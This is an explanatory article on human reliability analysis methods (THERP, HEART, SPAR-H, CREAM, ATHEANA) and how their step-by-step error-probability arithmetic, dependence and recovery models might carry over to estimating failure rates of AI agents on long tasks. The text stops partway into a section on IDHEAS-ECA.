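# Human Reliability Analysis and the Reliability of AI Agents

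## What human reliability analysis measures and why long agent tasks raise the same question

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people might make in a task and estimating the probability of each. Engineers first used it for nuclear weapons assembly and then for nuclear power stations, where they needed to know how much a plant's safety depended on an operator opening the right valve or a technician putting a pump back into service after a test. Analysts have since applied it to air traffic control, the oil industry and road vehicles (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*).

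The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of times people make a particular error divided by the number of chances they had to make it. If plant operators work a type of valve 1,000 times and turn the wrong one 3 times, the HEP is 3/1,000, or 0.003, and the reliability of the task is 1 − 0.003, or 0.997. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, dropped the older phrase "human error rate" because some readers believe a rate must be per hour. An HEP is normally a probability per demand, meaning each time the task calls for the action. Boring puts HEPs for skilled actions at around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which includes the valve example, within a full range from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure.

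Swain and Guttmann define an error narrowly, as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, with no suggestion of blame. An operator who answers an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next has made an error only if the plant required an answer within 3 seconds. A person can err by leaving a step out, by doing it wrongly, out of order, too early or too late, or by adding something that nobody asked for. Swain and Guttmann had the most trouble with added acts, because analysts can list the steps of a procedure but not everything else a person might do. The two could often give only a very broad range of probabilities for such acts. They left out sabotage, so their probabilities describe people who mean to do the right thing and sometimes fail.

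### What a risk assessment does with the number

The nuclear industry wants human error probabilities (HEPs) for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often they will combine to cause an accident. The *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the steps. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each starting event, they find the sequences of failures that would lead to core damage, multiply the probabilities along each sequence by the frequency of the starting event, and add up the results.

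In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. An automatic valve should then open, but fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, an operator should notice and open a second valve by hand, but fails to do so 3 times in 1,000. This sequence therefore causes damage with a frequency of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.003, or 3 in 100 million per year. If the operator's true human error probability (HEP) is 0.03, damage is ten times as frequent, even though the equipment is just as reliable.

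The multiplication also assumes that the valve and the operator fail independently. But the automatic valve may have stayed shut because a pressure gauge failed, and the operator may be reading the same gauge. The operator's usual 0.003 then no longer applies. If the operator always believes the false reading, the frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, more than 300 times the first answer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. The NRC's analysts give such cases particular attention.

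### Where the methods came from

Human reliability analysis began at Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, which the psychologist Alan Swain joined in 1961. In November 1962 he led a symposium on "human error quantification" at the Human Factors Society, where he presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which divides a task into steps and gives each one an error probability. Boring traces all later methods back to THERP, either as refinements or as attempts to fix its faults. Through the 1960s Swain and his colleagues collected error data, mostly from weapons assembly. According to Simon French of Manchester Business School, the early analysts treated a person like any other component that could fail, and traced the consequences of failure through the system.

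The nuclear power field adopted the idea in the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of October 1975, which the NRC counts as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) techniques. Swain and Guttmann were its human reliability analysts. The study only summarized their error calculations, and readers had trouble seeing how they had arrived at their numbers, so the two set out to write a handbook.

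On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes how the errors combined. Maintenance staff had taken the emergency feedwater supply out of service, so it was unavailable when the plant needed it. A relief valve stuck open, and its control-room light showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. The operators did not understand the state of the reactor, and they rejected the implications of instrument readings that contradicted what they believed.

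Work on the *Handbook* began before the accident. In September 1978, Swain reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that he and Guttmann had already been at work for two years. The accident increased demand for the *Handbook*. Sandia issued the draft in 1980 and the final version in 1983, and according to Boring, the method became a cornerstone of plant safety assurance at the NRC. A 2009 British review counted 39 distinct HRA methods.

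Forester and colleagues cite an industry study in which 51% of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 were attributed to human performance. They also cite a range of 60–90% for system failures across industries. Such percentages depend heavily on how far back the investigator traces the cause. For example, a badly designed indicator light can be classed as an equipment problem or as a designer's error. The figures do support the weaker claim that a risk assessment that ignored human actions would miss much of the risk.

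Nuclear regulation quantifies operator error, whereas airliner certification mostly does not. Aircraft manufacturers must show by calculation that dangerous equipment failures are rare enough, but to limit pilot error the authorities rely chiefly on cockpit design, training, procedures and a second pilot. Both industries have good safety records, so quantifying human error is evidently not the only way to manage it.

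Swain and Guttmann had little data for their human error probabilities (HEPs), and said openly that most were extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or their own best judgement. They usually printed a range beside each estimate, so ".01 (.002 to .02)" means a best estimate of 1 in 100 and about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside that range. They added that other analysts could propose other values. Decades later Swain told Boring that researchers had never supplied the hard data he wanted, and that his tables were "not written in stone".

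The rates of rare errors are hard to estimate, which explains part of the gap. Even in the simple valve example, three errors in 1,000 tries are statistically compatible with a true HEP anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.009.

### Agents, steps and the arithmetic of long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, file editor or command line, and reading the results. In each step, the model reasons about what to do, takes an action, and receives an observation, such as the text of a file or an error message. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations in one run. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program might search for the faulty function, read it, edit it, run the tests, read a failure, edit again and report that it has finished.

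On paper, an AI agent on a long task looks much like an operator working through a procedure. Each takes a sequence of actions, any of which can go wrong, and some mistakes are caught in time. The person in charge wants to know how often the whole task fails. The arithmetic is the same for both, but whether they are similar enough for the same methods to work is an open question.

Take a task with N necessary steps. Assume that each step succeeds with the same probability p, that no step's outcome affects another's, and that nobody can repair an error once made. The whole task then succeeds with probability

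P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^N.

At p = 0.99, an error rate of 1 in 100 per step, the chance of finishing 68 steps is 50.5%, and the chance of finishing 69 is 49.98%. For small error probabilities, the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half is about 0.69 divided by the error probability per step.

| Success per step (p) | Steps at which success first falls below one half | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
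|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 99% | 90% |

A per-step success rate that would look excellent on a short test is close to useless on a long job. Cutting the error probability tenfold only allows a job ten times as long at the same overall success rate. To finish 1,000 steps 99 times in 100, a person or an AI agent would need an error probability of about 1 in 100,000 per step, which is the bottom of the range that Boring gives for people.

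Under these assumptions, the formula also implies a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. If no failure has occurred yet, one is as likely at step 500 as at step 5. The rate would change for an operator who tires, an agent that loses track of its instructions as the trajectory grows, or a worker who finds the first few steps hardest.

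N also needs care, because it counts only the steps that must go right, and a trajectory usually contains others, such as a search that led nowhere or a second attempt at an edit. Agent steps also vary more than valve operations, which are fairly uniform. One step may open a file and the next may choose the design of a whole program, so giving both the same p is a simplification made for convenience.

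### Why this is only a baseline

The formula leaves out recovery, which is the detection and correction of an error before it has its consequence. Swain and Guttmann considered recovery normal: in a well-designed system, most errors cause no serious loss, either by luck or because something catches them. If e is the chance of an error at a step and r is the chance that someone or something catches and repairs it, the chance of an uncorrected error is e × (1 − r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, that chance falls to 0.001. The 69-step task that succeeded half the time now succeeds 93% of the time, though the worker makes as many errors as before. Anyone who estimates p by counting visible mistakes and ignoring repairs will predict far too many failures.

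Dependence is the degree to which failure of one action or check makes failure of another more likely. Swain and Guttmann distinguish the basic probability of an error, which considers a task in isolation, from the conditional probability, which accounts for success or failure on another task. They reported that inexperienced analysts' most common mistake was ignoring the links among people, equipment and working conditions, which made their estimates too optimistic.

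Dependence between errors can also make a chain of necessary steps less likely to fail. Suppose a worker misunderstands a 69-step job 1 time in 100 and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise does every step correctly. Each step has an error probability of 0.01, yet the whole task succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 50% if errors were independent. If errors never coincide, so that each failed run contains exactly one, the task fails in 69% of runs. The same per-step figure is therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 69%, even before accounting for recovery from errors. The rate cannot be higher than 69% because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. For longer tasks this limit becomes less useful, and at 100 steps it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

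Dependence between errors does harm when it affects the checks meant to catch them. An agent that misreads a requirement at the start may write a program that fits the misreading, then write tests that fit it too. The tests will pass, because they are not an independent check on the program. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island, where each new instrument reading gave the operators a chance to correct their mistake, but one mistaken belief about the reactor's condition led them to misinterpret the readings.

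The formula p^N serves as a reference line. Measured failure rates can be higher or lower than it predicts, and the direction of the gap is a clue to whether recovery, dependence or a changing hazard rate is involved. HRA is meant to add different probabilities for different steps, adjustments for conditions, credit for recovery and an allowance for dependence, all of which the formula lacks. Its developers did this for trained people following known procedures, using data they considered scarce.

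Two questions follow for AI agents. The first is whether these methods can predict how often an agent will fail at a long task, and the second is whether they can set a trustworthy upper limit on that failure rate. A prediction needs to be close on average, which may be enough for an operator who can tolerate occasional surprises. An upper limit must also hold in the bad cases, including those nobody listed, but it can still be useful if it is far too pessimistic.

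## Dividing a task into steps and giving each an error probability

To apply the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst lists the steps of a task, decides what could go wrong at each, looks up a probability for each error, adjusts it for the circumstances and combines the results. Swain (1963) developed the method by extending an approach that L. W. Rook had used to reduce errors in industrial production. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) is a companion to the *Handbook* with a worked case. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), written for an NRC training course, condenses the method into seven steps.

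In a small invented example, a technician has finished maintenance on a backup cooling pump and must return it to service by setting ten valves from a written procedure. The pump will work only if all ten are set correctly. A colleague may then check the valves.

### Listing the steps and the possible errors

In Bell and Swain's method, the analyst first visits the plant. The engineers who model the plant's equipment pick out the human actions that matter to safety. The analyst then goes through the procedure with an operator, asking questions until he could do the job himself or at least follow everything the operator does.

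Their worked example is a hypothetical procedure for a small leak of reactor coolant. Talking with the operator reveals several facts missing from the written procedure. At this plant, "verify" means check and, if necessary, correct, so an operator who finds a valve shut must open it. Four ventilation switches sit on a wall among dozens of similar ones, with nothing to show where the group is, which makes a wrong choice likely. The operators think of opening a set of five valves as a single task, although each valve is a separate piece of equipment.

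Boring writes that the field has no agreed standard for how finely to divide a task, which makes different methods hard to compare. The choice can greatly change the estimated failure rate. If the analyst gives each of the ten valve settings in the pump job an error probability of 0.003, the job fails about 3 times in 100. If the analyst treats the whole job as one action with that probability, it fails 3 times in 1,000. Kelly and Boring say analysts often misapply THERP in this second way, by assigning a probability to the top-level task without modelling its subtasks.

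The analyst next makes a table with a row for each step. Each row lists the equipment, the action, the location of the controls and the errors an operator might plausibly make, such as skipping the step, choosing the wrong control, turning it the wrong way or acting out of order. If a valve stands alone, has a distinctive shape and is clearly labeled, the analyst may rule out choosing the wrong one and keep only the chance of skipping it. Bell and Swain urge great care in ruling out errors, because most error probabilities in nuclear work are around 1 in 1,000, and even that can contribute substantially to the failure of a system. When in doubt about an error, they advise keeping it in the analysis, then testing how much it changes the total.

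The analyst may conclude that an operator could pick the wrong switch, but usually does not work out which switch that would be or what picking it would do to the plant. The later arithmetic cannot supply this information, so the total measures failure to do what the procedure requires and mostly leaves out the harm that a wrong action causes by itself.

### The event tree and the numbers that go into it

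An HRA event tree is a diagram of the task as a series of forks, normally in time order. At each fork, one branch represents doing the step correctly and the other represents an error. Ten forks give 1,024 possible paths, but in the pump job the analyst can end each path at its first error, because one wrong valve disables the pump. That leaves one path with no errors and ten that end in an error.

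To fill in the branches, the analyst looks for the closest match in the *Handbook*, whose 27 tables cover errors of omission, errors of commission, diagnosis, recovery and other topics. The number in the table is the nominal HEP, the error probability of a type of task before any adjustment. *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of university lecture slides, quotes three entries from the 1980 draft:

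| Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled controls | 0.003 |
| Failing to recognize that an item in front of the operator is in the wrong state | 0.01 |
| Turning a control the wrong way, under stress, when its design violates the usual convention | 0.5 |

The last entry is more than 150 times the first, so the choice of row can greatly change the estimate. If no row fits, the analyst uses the probability for a similar task. Bell and Swain count tasks as similar when the operator has to do similar things, even if the equipment looks completely different. They add that judging this similarity requires someone skilled in human performance.

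The wrong-control entry suits the pump job, so each valve gets 0.003. A fuller analysis would add a separate probability of skipping each valve. The tabled values assume the ordinary conditions that Bell and Swain list: the plant is running normally, no emergency is putting the operators under unusual stress, nobody is wearing protective clothing, the workers are qualified and have been in their posts for at least six months, management controls are about average for the industry, and the light and noise levels are adequate. Bell and Swain's own coolant leak example does not meet the condition about emergencies.

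When conditions differ, the analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by a factor for stress, experience and the type of task. Kelly and Boring list factors of up to 10 and call the product the basic HEP. Suppose conditions in the pump job are ordinary, so the basic HEP is still 0.003.

The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path. The chance of an error at the first valve is 0.003. The chance of getting the first valve right and the second wrong is 0.997 × 0.003, or 0.00299, and so on down to 0.00292 for a first error at the tenth valve. A run can have only one first error, so the analyst can add these ten probabilities to get 0.0296, or about 0.030.

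When every step has the same error probability, as in this example, the formula p^N gives the same answer as the tree with less work. The tree is more useful when the probabilities differ. Suppose one of the ten valves had a handle that turned the wrong way and the technician was under stress, so that the 0.5 entry applied. The job would fail 51% of the time, and the analyst could see from the tree which valve to fix.

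### How one error changes the chance of the next

Kelly and Boring distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In direct dependence, the outcome of the first task affects the second, for example when a mistake makes the next step harder or leaves the operator extremely anxious. In indirect dependence, an outside condition changes the relationship between the tasks. Stress creates indirect dependence if it makes operators start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor, but not if it only makes every error more likely.

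The *Handbook* defines five levels of dependence between two actions, each with a formula for the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the second action's failure probability if the two are independent, not the number of steps, as it was earlier.

| Dependence | Chance that the second action also fails | If N = 0.1 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
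| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five dependence equations are the same formula with different weights. Each is a weighted average of N, the second action's usual error probability, and 1, the probability of certain failure. The weight on certain failure is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Moderate dependence, with a weight of 1/7, can be pictured as the first failure causing the second in one case out of seven, while in the other six the second action has its usual chance of failing.

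The weight also sets a minimum probability that the second action fails after a first failure. At moderate dependence this minimum is 1 in 7, however good the person is. The last column of the table shows that someone who errs once in 1,000 tries when working independently is expected to err 14% of the time after a first failure.

These formulas all describe positive dependence, in which failure makes further failure more likely. A mistake can also make the next one less likely, as in Kelly and Boring's example of an operator who takes more care after an error sets off an audible signal. The five levels do not cover such cases, so Bell and Swain tell analysts to find another basis for them.

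*A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) reports that most HRA methods in practice use direct dependence from THERP. Direct dependence is the idea that "error begets error".

### Adding a checker

Bell and Swain usually leave out recovery, the correction of errors, until they have a first total for the task. If the task would not affect the plant's safety even if nobody corrected any errors, the analyst can drop it without finding out who might have corrected them. Otherwise, the analyst adds to the tree the ways someone or something could catch each error, such as an alarm, a later step that reveals the problem, or an instruction to go through the list again.

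Suppose the colleague in the pump job now checks all ten valves and misses 10% of wrong settings. Each error branch on the tree then forks again. The colleague finds and corrects the error with probability 0.9, which returns the job to the success path, and misses it with probability 0.1. If his misses are independent of the technician's mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected error at each valve is 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003, and the job fails with probability 0.003, a tenth of the probability without the check.

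But the technician and his colleague may well make the same mistake. Two valves may have confusing labels, the colleague may check from the same faulty drawing, or he may trust the technician and only glance at the valves. At moderate dependence he misses 23% of the technician's errors, and the job fails with probability 0.007. At high dependence he misses 55%, and the probability of failure rises to 0.016. At complete dependence he misses every error, so his check does not reduce the probability of failure.

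Under these formulas, making the checker independent can help more than making him more accurate. If the colleague were replaced by one who would never miss an error when working independently, but moderate dependence remained, the job would fail with probability 0.004. With the original checker, who misses one error in ten, that probability would be 0.003 if he were truly independent. Someone with a limited budget might therefore do more good by giving the checker a different drawing than by training him to concentrate harder.

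Bell and Swain apply the same reasoning to their coolant leak. They expect several people to be in the control room during such an event. But the shift supervisor is in charge, and the people who work for him are likely to follow his instructions and his line of thought. They therefore assume that the group is no more help than three licensed operators.

Without such restraint, multiplying the probabilities soon produces numbers that few people would believe. Three independent checkers who each miss 10% of errors would reduce the pump job's failure probability to 3 in 100,000. Nuclear analysts have debated whether to set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors, partly because splitting a task too finely or assuming independence without justification can make a serious accident sequence disappear from the results.

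### Why dependence hurts a check and helps a chain

Dependence raised the failure rate when there was a checker, but without one, dependence between the steps can lower it, as it did in the 69-step job. An example with two valves, each set wrongly 3 times in 1,000, shows why.

The chance of at least one error is the sum of the two error probabilities minus the chance of both errors together, since the sum counts those runs twice:

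P(at least one error) = 0.003 + 0.003 − P(both wrong).

If the errors are independent, they almost never coincide, and the probability of at least one error is 0.00599. At high dependence, half of the errors at the first valve come with an error at the second, and the probability falls to 0.0045. The technician makes the same number of errors over a year, but in fewer jobs. With a checker, the bad outcome is that both people fail, so P(both wrong) is the failure rate instead of a term to subtract.

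The calculation for all ten valves assumes that each step depends only on the one before. An error makes another more likely, so errors must be rarer after a success to keep the average at 0.003. At high dependence, the probability of an error after a success is 0.0015. The *Handbook* applies the same weighted average to a success that follows a success, which gives a probability of (1 + 0.997)/2 = 0.9985 and leaves 0.0015 for an error.

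| Dependence | Failure with a checker, if checker depends on technician | Failure without a checker, if each step depends on the last |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Low | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Moderate | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| High | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Complete | 0.030 | 0.003 |

(The two figures for high dependence agree only by coincidence.) Wrongly assuming that the steps are independent therefore makes an analyst somewhat too pessimistic about the job, while wrongly assuming that the checker is independent makes the analyst too optimistic, by a factor of more than five at high dependence.

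The benefit in the right-hand column appears only if each step's overall error rate stays at 0.003. Suppose the technician errs 3 times in 1,000 until he makes a mistake, and after that he is anxious and more likely to make others. His average error rate then rises above 0.003, but the chance of a clean job is still 0.997 to the tenth power, or 0.970, because dependence only affects the steps after a first mistake. Which case applies depends on whether the 0.003 was measured over all attempts at a step or only over attempts that followed a success. If the figure was borrowed from another industry, the analyst may have no way to find out.

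### How much evidence stands behind the dependence levels

Yang and Park write that Swain and Guttmann assigned the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 without a documented technical basis and recommended in the *Handbook* that the weights be revised when data became available. More than four decades later, analysts still use the original values.

To begin replacing them, Yang and Park took error records from student operators who had raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They chose students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they counted how often students failed the first and how often they failed both, then solved the dependence formula for the weight. The eight pairs they print have weights from 20% to 100%, all above the 14% that defines moderate dependence.

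These results are weak evidence that analysts have been assuming too little dependence, because each of the eight comes from one or two students who failed both actions. In one pair, only one of 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second, which gives a weight of 100%. One case out of one is statistically compatible with a true figure as low as 2.5%. Every printed pair also includes at least one student who failed both actions, and a pair without one would have had a weight of zero.

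Yang and Park's calculation also needs a value for N, the second action's failure probability without dependence. They could not get N from the experiment, so they used 0.001, the standard value for an action in SPAR-H, a simplified method based on THERP. But their students failed the first action in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time. If the true N for such students were 0.1, the lowest weight in the table would drop from 20% to 11%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are collecting more data. It gives some reason to take dependence seriously but does not firmly support any particular number.

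### Where the error probabilities came from, and Swain's defence of them

Kelly and Boring trace the *Handbook*'s other numbers to reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimation. Bell and Swain point out that the tables rely heavily on extrapolation. They also note that most of the values concern people following rules, with relatively little information about errors of interpretation or decision, such as misreading the state of the plant. This second weakness matters more in an emergency. The 1983 *Handbook* added models for the chance of a correct diagnosis. In the coolant-leak case, Bell and Swain avoid the problem by assuming that the operators have already diagnosed the leak correctly.

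Bell and Swain say the uncertainty ranges beside the values are matters of judgement, although they look like confidence limits calculated from a sample. Each range is meant to cover roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the error probabilities across all the situations in which people perform that action. It allows for differences among people and among plants.

This affects how uncertainty builds up over a task. Suppose the 0.003 in the pump job has a range of 0.001 to 0.009. The ten valves are in one plant, with one labelling system and one technician, so if the labels are bad, they are probably bad on all ten. The estimates for all ten valves would then be too low together, whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel out. The job's failure probability could therefore be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.086, and dividing the job into steps does not narrow that range.

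Bell and Swain defended the use of such numbers mainly by arguing that people behave similarly in similar tasks across industries. Tasks elsewhere may involve the same cues, interpretations, responses and responsibilities as tasks in a nuclear plant, and in their view the only significant difference may be the name of the facility. This argument is reasonable for a task such as picking a valve out of a row. It is harder to accept for a crew facing an accident that none of them has seen before, which is also the kind of situation the tables cover least.

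They also treated the tables as a default. An analyst who can find better data should use it, and should record enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the reason for each estimate. They conceded that the method relied on models that had "not been validated in the strictest sense", but saw value in a standard approach to including human error in risk assessments. A standard approach makes analyses easier to compare and bad assumptions easier to find, but agreement between two analysts does not show that their numbers are correct, because both may have used the same wrong table entry.

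When Bell and Swain wrote, the NRC was planning a data bank of human performance and collecting error data from simulators and maintenance work. Bell and Swain expected this to reduce the uncertainty considerably, but Swain later said that expectation had not been met. Part of the difficulty is sample size. Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, told Boring and others that researchers would need many more participants, or much longer studies, to observe errors this rare. If an error happens 3 times in 1,000, they would need more than 3,000 attempts under comparable conditions to see it ten times.

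When information is poor, Bell and Swain recommend a bounding analysis instead of a best estimate. The analyst looks for a figure that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. If the plant is safe enough even at that figure, the exact rate isn't needed. In the pump job, a cautious analyst might assume that the checker catches no errors and use 0.086 as the failure probability. That figure is almost thirty times the estimate with an independent checker, and it still depends on someone's judgement that 0.009 is high enough for each valve.

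## Adjusting error rates for working conditions

A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as time pressure, a badly written procedure or a confusing display, that raises or lowers the probability of an error. THERP allows for some of these with its multipliers for stress and inexperience, but its analysts spend most of their effort finding the table row closest to each small action. From the 1980s, other developers created methods that focus more on working conditions. Most of these methods start from a few very general kinds of task, and the analyst mainly judges how bad the conditions are.

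### Generic tasks in HEART

J. C. Williams presented the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s, and British analysts still use it widely. The analyst starts by choosing the closest of eight task types. A ninth type, with a nominal HEP of 0.03, covers tasks that fit none of the eight.

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
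| B | Changing or restoring the state of a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| C | Complex, needing a lot of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| E | Routine, quick and highly practised, needing little skill | 0.02 |
| F | Changing or restoring the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
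| G | Completely familiar and frequent, done by a motivated expert who has time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |
| H | Responding to a command when an automated supervisory system interprets the situation accurately | 0.00002 |

Setting ten valves from a written procedure is a type F task in HEART, so the technician's whole job starts with an error probability of 0.003. THERP gave 0.030 without a checker and 0.003 with an independent one. HEART accounts for both the checker and his independence with the phrase "some checking," which makes the method quick but leaves the analyst little to examine.

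Williams also listed 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum effect, which is the most that the condition could multiply the HEP. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation has a maximum effect of 17, a shortage of time 11 and low morale 1.2. Conditions are seldom at their worst, so the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect is present. The formula is

HEP = nominal HEP × product of [(maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1],

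with one bracket for each condition. If the pump technician is short of time and the analyst judges the shortage to be 40% of the worst case, the bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5, and the HEP rises from 0.003 to 0.015. An analyst who put the proportion at 20% would get 0.009, and one who put it at 80% would get 0.027. The method gives them little help in settling the disagreement.

In a standard teaching example, an inexperienced operator must isolate a bypass pipe at a chemical plant that may soon close. The task is type F, and the analyst assigns multipliers of 1.8 for inexperience, 6 for being used to the opposite technique, 3.4 for misjudging the danger, 2.2 for conflicting objectives and 1.12 for low morale. Together they multiply the nominal HEP by about 90, to 0.27. The analyst can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. For example, retraining the operator in the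 right technique would remove the factor of 6 and bring the HEP down to 0.045.

Outsiders cannot check how Williams arrived at the maximum effects, because he never fully released the data behind them. The formula can also produce error probabilities above 1. For a complex task (type C) under the worst shortage of time, it gives 0.16 × 11, or 1.76.

### Eight factors and a correction in SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, reduces the task types to two, diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do about it) and action (carrying out the response). The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. If a task involves both, the analyst calculates an HEP for each and adds them.

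The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. According to Boring and Blackman, both of the Idaho laboratory, the multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and some factors also have multipliers for better than normal conditions. These are the extreme values for diagnosis:

| Factor | Best rating | Worst rating short of certain failure |
|---|---|---|
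| Available time | × 0.01 | × 10 |
| Stress | × 1 | × 5 |
| Complexity | × 0.1 | × 5 |
| Experience and training | × 0.5 | × 10 |
| Procedures | × 0.5 | × 50 |
| Ergonomics, including displays and controls | × 0.5 | × 50 |
| Fitness for duty | × 1 | × 5 |
| Work processes | × 0.8 | × 2 |

If the operator is unfit for duty or has too little time to do the task, the analyst sets the human error probability to 1.

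Suppose a crew must diagnose a highly complex fault (× 5) under extreme stress (× 5) with poor procedures (× 5). The composite multiplier is 125, and 0.01 × 125 is 1.25, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, SPAR-H therefore replaces plain multiplication with

HEP = (nominal HEP × composite) / (nominal HEP × (composite − 1) + 1).

For this crew the result is 1.25 / 2.24, or 0.56.

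The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 125 gives odds of 125 to 99, which is a probability of 125/224, or 0.56. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. When the probability is small, it almost equals the odds, so the correction hardly changes the result until the adjusted HEP is large.

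Because the correction applies only when there are three or more bad factors, adding a bad factor can lower the HEP. An inexperienced crew (× 10) with poor displays (× 10) has two bad factors, so plain multiplication applies and the HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1, meaning certain failure. If work processes are also poor (× 2), the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.67. Applying the correction in every case would remove this inconsistency and give 0.50 for the first crew.

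Multiplication can also make the HEP too low. With the best rating on every factor, the HEP for diagnosis would be 1 in a million, a tenth of the lowest value Boring gives for people. A method that multiplies favourable factors therefore needs a lower limit on the HEP as well as an upper one.

### Control over the situation, and traps

Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from 1998, replaces the list of task types with four control modes. In Hollnagel's view, how reliably people act depends mainly on how much control they have over what is happening. In the scrambled mode, people are close to panic and choose their next action almost at random. In the opportunistic mode, they react to whatever stands out. In the tactical mode, they follow known rules or procedures, and in the strategic mode, they also plan ahead.

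To find the control mode, the analyst considers nine conditions: the organization, the working environment, the equipment and its displays, the procedures, the number of goals to pursue at once, the time available, the time of day, training, and how well the crew works together. The analyst rates each one as improving reliability, reducing it or making no significant difference, then counts the improvements and reductions and reads the mode off a chart.

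| Control mode | Range of error probability |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 |

The strategic range spans a factor of 2,000, and an HEP of 0.005 fits both the strategic and the tactical mode. These ranges are useful for deciding which tasks need closer analysis, but they are too wide for most risk calculations. CREAM's extended version produces a single number by multiplying nominal probabilities for specific failures by factors for the nine conditions, much as HEART and SPAR-H do.

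A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, instead treats serious errors as actions that often make sense given what people believe at the time. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument led them to think the cooling system had too much water, and their training had taught them to avoid overfilling it. A multiplier for stress would not account for this error, since a calm crew with the same instrument and training might have done the same.

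An ATHEANA analyst first describes how the accident would normally unfold and what the operators would expect to see. The analyst then names the human failure of interest, for example shutting off cooling that the plant needs, and looks for deviations from the normal course that would make this failure look right. A gauge may have failed, or the fault may start out looking like a more familiar one for which the crew has a well-practised response. ATHEANA's developers call such a combination of plant conditions and performance shaping factors an error-forcing context. The contribution of each context to the HEP is

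P(context) × P(wrong action, given the context) × P(no recovery, given both).

Suppose that a misleading context arises in 2% of accidents of some type. In that context, half of crews take the wrong action, and 40% of those do not correct it in time. The context therefore contributes 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.004, to the overall probability of failure. If crews in the other 98% of accidents fail 1 time in 1,000, the total is about 0.005. Four fifths of it comes from a context that an analyst thinking about a typical accident might never consider.

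In ATHEANA, experts who know the plant estimate the error probabilities for each context instead of starting from a table of nominal values. The method's main strength is therefore its search for contexts, and its estimates depend on whether the experts thought of the right ones and judged them well.

### Mistakes and lack of time in IDHEAS-ECA

By the 2000s the NRC had many methods to choose from, and its commissioners asked for either a single model or guidance on when to use each method. The staff responded in part with the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in October 2022. It covers situations that the older methods did not, such as work with portable emergency equipment outside the control room.

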